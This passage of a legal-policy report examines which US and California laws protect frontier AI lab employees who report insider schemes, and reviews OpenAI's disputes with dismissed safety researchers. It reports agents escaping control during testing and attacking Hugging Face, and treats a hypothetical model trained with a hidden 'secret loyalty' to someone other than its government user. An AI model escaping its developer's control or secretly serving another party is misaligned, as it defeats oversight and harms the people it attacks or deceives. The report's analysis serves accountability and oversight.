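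| Where does the employee complain? | Federal court | The Department of Labor within 180 days, then federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide |
| How much back pay? | Double, with interest | The amount lost, with interest |
| Can a contract require private arbitration? | Generally yes | No |

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports of mail, wire and bank fraud, which the SEC does not police, as well as reports of securities fraud and breaches of SEC rules. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property, which covers many ways an executive might steal from a lab.

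The SEC may pay a larger award to a private lab employee who reports internally, but an employee who does that first has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company fires them before they go to the SEC. Filing a tip with the SEC and then telling the company the same day avoids part of this problem, but perhaps not all of it, because a company that did not know about an anonymous tip could argue that it cannot have fired the employee for sending one. Staff in California can rely on section 1102.5, which also protects internal reports.

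One part of Sarbanes-Oxley does apply to every employer. Under it, anyone who deliberately retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence faces up to ten years in prison. Only prosecutors can enforce it, so an employee can't use it to recover lost pay.

### Which frontier developers are public?

As of December 2026, most of the leading American labs are public companies or belong to one. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which has long been public, and Meta is public too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

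OpenAI is the main exception. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). A confidential draft filing does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley's retaliation rules.

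Two engineers who make the same report can therefore have different rights. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic and one at OpenAI each tell their company's general counsel that an executive has lied to investors, and each loses their job a week later. Only the Anthropic engineer can bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. The OpenAI engineer has no Dodd-Frank claim either, unless they had already reported to the SEC. An Anthropic engineer dismissed over the summer, before the company's listing, would have been in the same position as the OpenAI engineer.

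OpenAI staff might argue that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects them as employees of a contractor to public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the act to employees of private firms that advised and managed public mutual funds. But those firms did nearly all of the funds' work. Selling AI services to public companies is a much weaker connection, and a court might well reject the argument.

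Google DeepMind's London staff can file tips with the SEC and receive awards, and the SEC lists the United Kingdom among the largest foreign sources of tips. But American courts have generally refused to apply either retaliation law to people who work abroad, so those employees would have to rely mainly on British law for protection.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

The best-known attempt to use the SEC against a frontier developer concerned contracts, not a model. On 1 July 2024, less than six weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit documents, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. It represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News'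 *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) sets out the letter's four main allegations:

- **Disparagement.** The clauses against criticising OpenAI made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- **Consent.** Employees needed the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- **Secrecy.** Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements were themselves evidence of a violation.
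- **Awards.** Employees had to give up compensation that Congress had intended for whistleblowers.

The consent clause would have been the most useful to anyone running an insider scheme, because an employee who obeyed it would have had to tell the company before reporting to the government, and the company could then have refused permission. The award clause resembles the one the SEC had fined Monolith for a year earlier. The documents published by Vox support the allegations about disparagement and secrecy, while the allegations about consent and awards rest on documents that the lawyers gave to the SEC.

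The lawyers asked the SEC to make companies stop using such agreements and tell current and former employees that the old ones were void. They also asked for fines even where a company had already corrected its contracts, action against companies that had enforced the agreements, and awards for the people who had reported them. The SEC could pay an award only if the fine met the $1 million threshold. Whistleblowers would get nothing from a penalty like Monolith's, which is below that threshold, but would get between $1 million and $3 million from one like D.E. Shaw's.

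OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her reply did not directly address the allegations about consent and awards. A policy is also a weak defence if the contract contradicts it, because a departing employee is likely to pay more attention to the document that puts their equity at risk.

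Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had received the letter from whistleblowers, spoke to OpenAI twice in July and asked for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions and a deadline of 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time, and how they had ended. The question about permission was especially useful because the answer could show whether the alleged consent clause had stopped anyone.

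An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. The agency also does not normally announce investigations that it closes without charges. This confidentiality protects whistleblowers, but it can also keep other employees from learning whether a complaint like theirs achieved anything.

The complaint showed that employees can report a private lab to the SEC without evidence of fraud. A contract that impedes reports to the agency is itself a violation, and a copy of it may be all the evidence the employee needs.

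### Dangers that mislead no investor

In their letter, the lawyers also tried to connect the SEC to AI safety more broadly. They cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they read as making every federal agency responsible for reducing AI's risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and even while in force it could not give the SEC powers that Congress had not granted.

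A danger to the public therefore concerns the SEC only through its effect on investors or markets. Suppose an employee discovers that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company has told investors that its models might have such abilities, it has probably not deceived them, however dangerous the model is, and the employee may have less to report. If it has told them that its tests found no such ability, and its managers know otherwise, the employee may be able to report a false statement. The SEC would still have to show that the statement was important to a reasonable investor.

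When a company goes public, its employees can see more of what it tells investors. A public company must publish regular reports, and its executives certify the financial ones. If Anthropic described its controls on unreleased models in one of those reports, an employee who knew that an executive had bypassed them could compare the description with what happened. At OpenAI, similar statements may appear only in private documents for investors, which most employees never see.

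The SEC's remedies also follow from its purpose. It can seek penalties, recover illegal profits, ask a court to bar someone from running a public company, and refer a case to criminal prosecutors. These are serious threats to an executive who wants to get rich, but they do much less about a model with a secret loyalty, because the SEC has no authority to order a lab, on safety grounds, to retrain a model or stop using it.

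## Which insider schemes could an employee lawfully report?

An employee can lawfully report a scheme that involves an ordinary crime, such as hacking, or a breach of SB 53's rules on how a company manages and describes its risks. A secret loyalty is harder to fit into existing law, and leaders could quietly use a model for political advantage without breaking any law. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic danger, but this protection is of limited help because it mostly concerns models acting on their own rather than people misusing them.

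### Five schemes

Suppose each of these happens at a large frontier developer in California:

1. **Trading:** executives secretly trade shares for themselves on an unreleased model's forecasts.
2. **Hacking:** executives direct a model to break into a rival's network.
3. **Secret loyalty:** a small team trains a secret loyalty into a model meant for government customers.
4. **Political use:** leaders keep a model's strategic and persuasive abilities to themselves, for lobbying and political planning.
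5. **Omitted risk:** the company's staff assess a dangerous internal use, and its leaders leave that assessment out of the risk summary they owe the state.

The table assumes the employee has solid evidence of the facts and shows whether those facts would qualify under each law. "Yes" and "no" follow from the text of the law or from settled cases. "Likely", "unlikely" and "unclear" mark questions a court would have to decide. S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a bill, so its column shows what it would cover as drafted.

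| Scheme | SB 53: catastrophic danger | SB 53: breach of its transparency rules | Section 1102.5: any violation of law | S. 1792 (proposed) | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | No | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Hacking | Unlikely | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Secret loyalty | Unclear | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Political use | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
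| Omitted risk | Likely | Yes | Yes | Likely | Unlikely |

### Ordinary crimes committed with a model

Hacking is the simplest case. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into another company's computers. A person who wilfully causes a crime is as guilty as one who commits it directly, so the executives cannot escape liability by having a model do the hacking. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the executives ordered a break-in can report it under section 1102.5, for example to the FBI or the California Attorney General.

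Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking, so an engineer could decline to assign chips to the attack. The U.S. Senate text of S. 1792 does not list refusing an order among the acts the bill would protect.

An employee may confront the executive responsible before telling anyone else. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub worker complained to the owner about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her. California's Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects such a complaint even if the person who hears it already knows about the violation. The engineer would therefore have a legal claim if fired for confronting the executive, but the confrontation would also warn the executive and allow time to delete the logs.

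The trading scheme is less certain because trading on better forecasts is not illegal in itself. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people commit securities fraud if they secretly trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. The forecasts would probably count as the lab's confidential information, even if the model had produced them entirely from public data. *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) supports this. A Wall Street Journal columnist had told traders what upcoming columns would contain. The Court treated that information as the newspaper's property and upheld convictions for mail and wire fraud, although it split evenly on securities fraud.

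Whether executives commit misappropriation fraud by trading on the company's AI forecasts depends largely on whether they deceived the company. Under *O'Hagan*, they would not commit this fraud if they told the company about their plans first. The company could also trade openly on its own account, using forecasts based on public data. An employee who sees only a forecasting job on the company's chips therefore has little to report, but profits flowing to a friend's investment fund would suggest that the executives were hiding something. If the model had read customers' confidential documents, even trades that the company approved might breach a duty to those customers.

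The employee would report the executives' trades to the SEC if they involved shares, or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission if they involved oil futures. The SEC would have little interest in the hacking scheme unless someone traded on the stolen information or the company misled its investors.

### Why the catastrophic-danger route misses most schemes

Under SB 53, a crime or cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the act does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, however large. On that reading, a covered employee could report the danger that a model might attack a hospital network on its own and kill 60 patients, but could not use this route to report an executive who was preparing to order the attack.

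That reading may be too absolute, because a person can direct an attack without supervising it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept going for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If an executive gave a similar group of agents one instruction and did not check on them for two days, an employee could argue that nobody had meaningfully overseen them. A court would have to decide whether the original instruction was enough oversight, and this question will come up more often as agents work for longer on their own.

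Even if the employee won that argument, the hacking scheme would have to threaten enough deaths, injuries or property loss to meet the act's threshold. Stealing a rival's most valuable model might cause a large enough financial loss. The transparency rules in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) define property to include intangible property, but the whistleblower section has no such definition, so it is unclear whether a copied model would count as lost property there. A fall in the rival's share price after the theft would not count under either part of the act.

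The trading scheme does not qualify because insider trading is not one of the crimes the act lists, and the executives are making the trades themselves.

This design has a reasonable defence. Section 1102.5 already lets any employee report crimes that people direct, and lawmakers may have wanted the catastrophic-risk rule for dangers that no existing law addressed. The requirement also applies only to crimes and cyberattacks. If an executive used a model for expert help in making a biological weapon, the act would still cover the danger, however closely the executive supervised the model.

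The gap is more serious before anyone has committed a crime. Suppose an executive has a model collect thousands of unknown software flaws and keeps them from the companies that could fix them. Finding flaws is often legal, and an employee may have no evidence of what the executive plans to do with them. Section 1102.5 would offer the employee little protection, and SB 53 might also offer little if the executive intended to direct any attack personally. S. 1792 would be more useful because it covers substantial dangers to public safety or national security whether or not a person directs the model.

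OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The wording Constantin quotes has no exception for attacks ordered by a person. If lawmakers adopted this wording, an employee could report a company that ran the hacking scheme without the required monitoring.

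### Internal use and false statements

SB 53's rules for companies give employees a better basis for a report, because a breach does not have to endanger 50 people or involve a model acting alone. The omitted risk is the clearest example, since leaders who hold back a completed assessment break the company's duty to send the state a summary of "any" such assessment. They probably also break the ban on materially misleading statements, which is not limited to public statements.

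The word "any" leaves a loophole, since leaders who never assess a dangerous use have no assessment to summarise. The employee would then have to rely on the frontier AI framework, which must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. If the company promises in its framework to do an assessment before any such use, skipping it is a violation. A vaguer framework would leave more for a court to interpret. Ziosi lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the act, and this choice will affect how much employees can report.

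The hacking cell is unclear for the same reason. If a company has promised to review or log the internal use of models with dangerous hacking abilities, executives who secretly use one against a rival may break that promise. The trading scheme is less likely to violate the framework, because the framework deals with catastrophic risk. Asking a model for forecasts also would not breach the framework's rules on protecting weights, because it doesn't change or move them.

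An employee may also struggle to discover that the summary omits something. An infrastructure engineer might see the dangerous use in the logs but not the summary sent to the state, and the person who drafts the summary might never see the logs. The engineer could report what they know to the Office of Emergency Services, which holds the summary and can compare it with the engineer's account. Section 1102.5 would protect that report if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. A safety researcher could instead report to the Attorney General under section 1107.1, and the Attorney General may pass the report to other state agencies.

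The researcher could probably also report the danger itself, because a use that belongs in a summary of catastrophic risks is likely to involve the kind of harm that covered employees may report.

Public statements are easier to check. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company told the public its testing was under strict control and constant oversight. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

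An engineer who saw those signs in June could have compared them with the company's assurances and reported a misleading statement. People could have disagreed about whether the assurances concerned catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires, or only the ordinary security of tests. OpenAI disputes the suit's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

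The lawsuit could also widen what employees may report. Tech Policy Press finds it unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who foresaw the danger before the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. If the courts accept California's public nuisance claim, an employee could report similar conduct under section 1102.5 as a violation of law, without showing that it threatened 50 lives. Even before a ruling, an employee could cite the state's complaint as evidence that it was reasonable to believe the conduct was illegal.

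### A secret loyalty in a government model

Training a secret loyalty into a model may be legal, but selling that model to a government without disclosing the loyalty probably is not, because the company would arguably be defrauding its customer. The sale may also break the US False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly cause the government to pay false claims. An employee who finds the training data before the sale would have a weaker argument that anyone has broken the law, unless there is evidence that the team plans to deceive the customer.

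SB 53's transparency rules may apply earlier, because training a hidden loyalty changes the model's weights, and frameworks must address unauthorised changes by insiders. If a few engineers did this without their managers' knowledge, the change was plainly unauthorised. The case is less clear if the chief executive approved it. The company might argue that this approval made the change authorised, while an employee could reply that the framework required a review that never took place. The rules also cover only frontier models, so a smaller model built for one agency could fall outside them.

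The company might then tell the customer that it had checked the model and found no hidden objectives. That statement would be false, but SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the schemers had deceived the colleagues who wrote it, the company could claim the exemption. Courts often treat what an executive knows as what the company knows, but they may not do so when the executive is acting against the company. The schemers could therefore strengthen the company's defence by hiding the scheme from more of their colleagues.

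The catastrophic-danger route has an advantage here because it covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", whether or not the model acts under human supervision. The government agency would be the user, so a model that secretly obeyed someone else would arguably be evading the agency's control, even if the developer's own chief executive was giving the orders. This route also covers smaller foundation models. But the employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that one incident could cause enormous harm. That might be possible for a model that helps control military drones, but not for one that sorts planning applications.

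Trade secrets could complicate a report about hidden training data. Section 1102.5 does not restrict employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity would help, but a court might have to decide whether it also protects the employee's job. Section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exception, so the safety researcher may be better protected than the engineer.

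S. 1792 would protect reports of fraud against the federal government. It would also protect reports of the danger to national security if the company had failed to respond appropriately to that danger. Its separate protection for reports of security vulnerabilities probably would not apply, because the insiders here altered a model they already had.

Employees of federal contractors already have some of these protections. Two federal laws, one for defence and NASA contracts and the other for most civilian agencies, protect employees who report either a violation of law related to a federal contract or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee can report to the customer agency's inspector general, an independent official who investigates fraud and abuse, or to a member of Congress. The laws make exceptions for intelligence agencies, where a secret loyalty could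 be especially dangerous.

### Political use that breaks no law

Suppose a lab's leaders discover that a new model is exceptionally good at predicting how legislators will vote and which arguments will move them. They keep the model private and use it to plan a campaign against a bill that would regulate their company, and later to choose political allies for one of the founders.

No general law requires a company to sell its best model or tell the public what that model can do. The First Amendment protects lobbying and political speech. Federal lobbying law requires companies to disclose how much they spend, which issues they lobby on and who lobbies for them, but not what software they used to choose their arguments. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include persuasion or political influence, and the law does not require a transparency report for a model used only inside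 the company.

A company could promise more in its framework, but it does not have to. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework. Without a specific promise about persuasive models, an employee would struggle to identify a breach.

Some versions of the scheme would cross a legal line:

- Federal law bars corporations from contributing to candidates for federal office, and free use of a valuable model can count as a contribution.
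- California forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes.
- Executives who falsely told investors that the company had no stronger unreleased model could commit securities fraud if the claim mattered to investors.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence does not violate the SEC's ban on misleading statements unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. It would therefore be hard for the SEC to act against leaders who never mention the model.

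A founder who used company resources for personal political aims might breach a duty to shareholders. The California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline accepts calls about such breaches, but section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects reports of violations of statutes, rules and regulations. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors' duties come largely from court decisions. An employee who reported such a breach to the hotline could therefore lack protection under section 1102.5.

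S. 1792 might apply if the political plan threatened national security. A plan to use the model to seize control of the government would be dangerous and illegal, while a plan for a lobbying campaign would be neither. For plans between those extremes, courts would probably consider the danger too speculative.

A good reason not to protect every report of this kind is that an employee who disliked a company's politics could hand its lobbying strategy to an official on the other side. A narrower solution would require labs to tell a regulator about the most important abilities, including persuasion, of the models they use internally. Leaders who hid those abilities would then be breaking the law, and employees could report them without proving that the politics were dangerous.

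### A safety researcher, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose three people notice each scheme: a safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, an infrastructure engineer who allocates chips and maintains usage logs, and a contractor who attacks models to find their weaknesses. This table shows whether current law would protect each of them from retaliation if they had good evidence and reported the scheme to the recipient shown.

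| Scheme | Where to report | Safety researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | SEC | Likely | Likely | Unclear |
| Hacking | FBI or California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Secret loyalty | Federal customer's inspector general or California Attorney General | Likely | Likely | Unclear |
| Political use | No clear protected recipient | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
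| Omitted risk | Office of Emergency Services or California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |

Section 1102.5 protects both the researcher and the engineer when they report lawbreaking, so the same answers apply to both. Their rights differ when the only ground for a report is a catastrophic danger. If the team has not yet offered the disloyal model to any customer, the researcher could still report the danger as a covered employee. The engineer could do so only if a court accepted that maintaining logs or protecting weights makes someone responsible for addressing critical safety incidents.

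Employees may also worry about their relatives' jobs. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Bay Area spouses often both work in AI, and that SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect relatives. But Section 1102.5 forbids employers from punishing an employee because a family member made a protected report, so engineers whose spouses work at the same lab have another reason to frame what they report as a violation of law.

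The contractor has much less protection, even with the same evidence. California's whistleblower laws would help only if a court decided that the contractor was really an employee. The contractor can still send the SEC a tip about the trading scheme, but Dodd-Frank's retaliation rule concerns the terms of "employment", so it is unclear whether a self-employed person could sue after losing the work.

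The contractor could have a stronger case if a model with a secret loyalty were sold to the federal government. The False Claims Act expressly protects contractors and agents, as well as employees, who try to stop fraud against the government. The contractor would have to connect the hidden training to a false claim for payment, which would be difficult before the government had bought anything.

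SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so a contractor could report there. The office must review companies' incident reports, but reviewing the public's is optional, and the act does not stop a lab from ending the contract in response. S. 1792 would protect the contractor against retaliation for reporting the hacking scheme. The bill does not cover violations of state law, so it would protect a report of the omitted risk only if the danger were serious enough.

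## What has happened to lab employees who raised concerns?

OpenAI has dismissed several employees who raised concerns about safety or security, and it denies that the concerns were the reason. The largest dispute is over three safety researchers it fired around 1 October 2026. Two of them say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations, and California's whistleblower laws probably do not protect such contacts. No court appears to have ruled on any of these dismissals, and none of the employees has publicly alleged an insider scheme.

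### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who belonged to the team led by Sutskever and Leike, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the company accused both of leaking confidential information. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

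Aschenbrenner gave his side that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company gave him a formal warning after he shared it with board members. He described the alleged leak as a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

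In the second dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026 after she opposed a plan to release erotica on ChatGPT. The radio station KFGO, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male coworker. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if she could prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting, she might have no whistleblower claim, because a company can usually sell erotica to adults without breaking the law or endangering public safety.

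### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. They also studied monitorability, or how well people can detect misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack independently, and METR published its report in late August.

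The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

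A week later the researchers published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Each also described on social media what OpenAI had told them. The table draws on the letter and on two articles that quote those posts, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

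| | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
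| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment and worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

In the letter, the three also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit AI systems that people cannot monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

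OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety specifically brought up METR, but he was told this orally and has nothing in writing.

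More of the company's case came out later in October. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

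Disappearing messages are weak evidence for or against a leak. Someone leaking a model design would want them, but so would a security-conscious researcher having an ordinary conversation. Because the messages are gone, the researchers also can't show that they were harmless.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks each person shared, who received that information, or which written rule the sharing broke. It is also unclear whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

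### The response inside and outside OpenAI

In their letter, the researchers said that their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang urged employees to take a stand, warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Forlini describes continuing controversy among the staff, but nobody has measured how many now keep quiet. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who cannot tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations.

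Supporters of whistleblowers quickly took the researchers' side. One campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) said that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Koch and his co-authors pointed to the timing. On 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals followed two days later. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can promise evaluators access and still insist on deciding which employees share information and what they share.

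On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer. As of early December, no reply from OpenAI was publicly known.

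The same letter, which Constantin summarises, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. California law can protect employees who give such warnings from retaliation, but it cannot make managers act on them.

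None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because an employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5, and a private settlement or arbitration might never become public.

### Is an outside evaluator a lawful recipient?

SB 53 almost certainly does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Section 1107.1 covers reports only to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit with no authority over OpenAI's staff. An employee might argue that OpenAI gave METR authority to investigate by asking for an independent report, but METR's investigators would still not be OpenAI employees.

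Section 1102.5 has much the same limits, but it also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes a worker has reported lawbreaking to a government agency or may do so. An employee fired only for talking to METR probably would not have a claim, but one fired because the lab feared that the conversation would lead to a report to the Attorney General might.

Whether an employee's report is protected can therefore depend on who runs the evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, would probably count as a federal authority, but Britain's AI Security Institute would not, even if it received the same evidence. The proposed federal bill, S. 1792, does not list outside evaluators either. It does protect internal reports, but it is unclear whether a court would extend that protection to reports made to an evaluator the company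 had brought in.

The three researchers describe their outside contacts as authorised work and have not based their defence on whistleblower law. Because they deny leaking anything, they cannot easily argue that a leak was a protected disclosure. They might have a better claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability with board members and senior executives, at least some of whom probably had authority over him. He would still need to show that he had reported a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

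### Connecting a report to a dismissal

A covered employee who lost their job a month after making a protected report would have to show that the report contributed to the decision. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said that his supervisor had told him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back. He complained to an ethics hotline, and the company later fired him, citing poor sales. The California Supreme Court held that under section 1102.5 he did not have to prove that the company's explanation was false. SB 53 applies the same contributing-factor test.

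The employee's most useful evidence would be:

- **Knowledge.** The people who chose to dismiss the employee knew about the report, or someone who knew about it influenced them.
- **Timing.** The company began to criticise or investigate the employee soon after the report. For reports of lawbreaking, a California law in force since 2024 presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days, though the employer can rebut this.
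- **Treatment of others.** Colleagues who broke the same rule but had reported nothing kept their jobs.
- **Changing explanations.** The company gave one reason at the dismissal meeting and another in public or in court.

When an employee reports a concern anonymously, it is harder to prove that the company knew who made the report. Most of the other evidence is in the company's email and personnel files. A dismissed employee immediately loses access to these, and copying them beforehand could be another breach of confidentiality. Korbak says a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. A lawsuit would let his lawyers demand internal messages, but he would have to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

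The public evidence about the October dismissals is mixed. If Balesni and Korbak have accurately described what they were told, contacts with safety organisations contributed to at least two of the dismissals. But the law probably did not protect those contacts, so proving that they were the reason could help OpenAI by showing a lawful motive. The explanation Wang says she received has nothing to do with a safety report. Three different explanations on the same occasion might point to a common motive that OpenAI has not admitted, or one investigation might have found three separate violations.

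### How a company could show it would have acted anyway

A company that argues it would have dismissed the employee anyway must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Employers sometimes succeed. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the county won before trial by showing that it would have ended a worker's employment anyway for insubordination and other misconduct.

A lab that fired a researcher for leaking would want to show that a written rule was already in force, that the researcher knew about it, and that the lab had dismissed others for similar breaches. It would also help if the investigation had begun before the researcher reported anything. The lab might not need to prove that the leak happened, because the question is why it fired the researcher, and a sincere but mistaken belief that the researcher leaked can be a genuine reason.

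OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its rules "in real time". This disagreement would be central here. A dated OpenAI policy forbidding what Korbak did would make his position much weaker. If the rules were still changing, OpenAI would struggle to show that it would have dismissed any employee for the same conduct. Wang's account should be easier to check, since her requests to remove the email access ought to have left records with the IT department.

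### Why confidentiality is both a good reason and a good pretext

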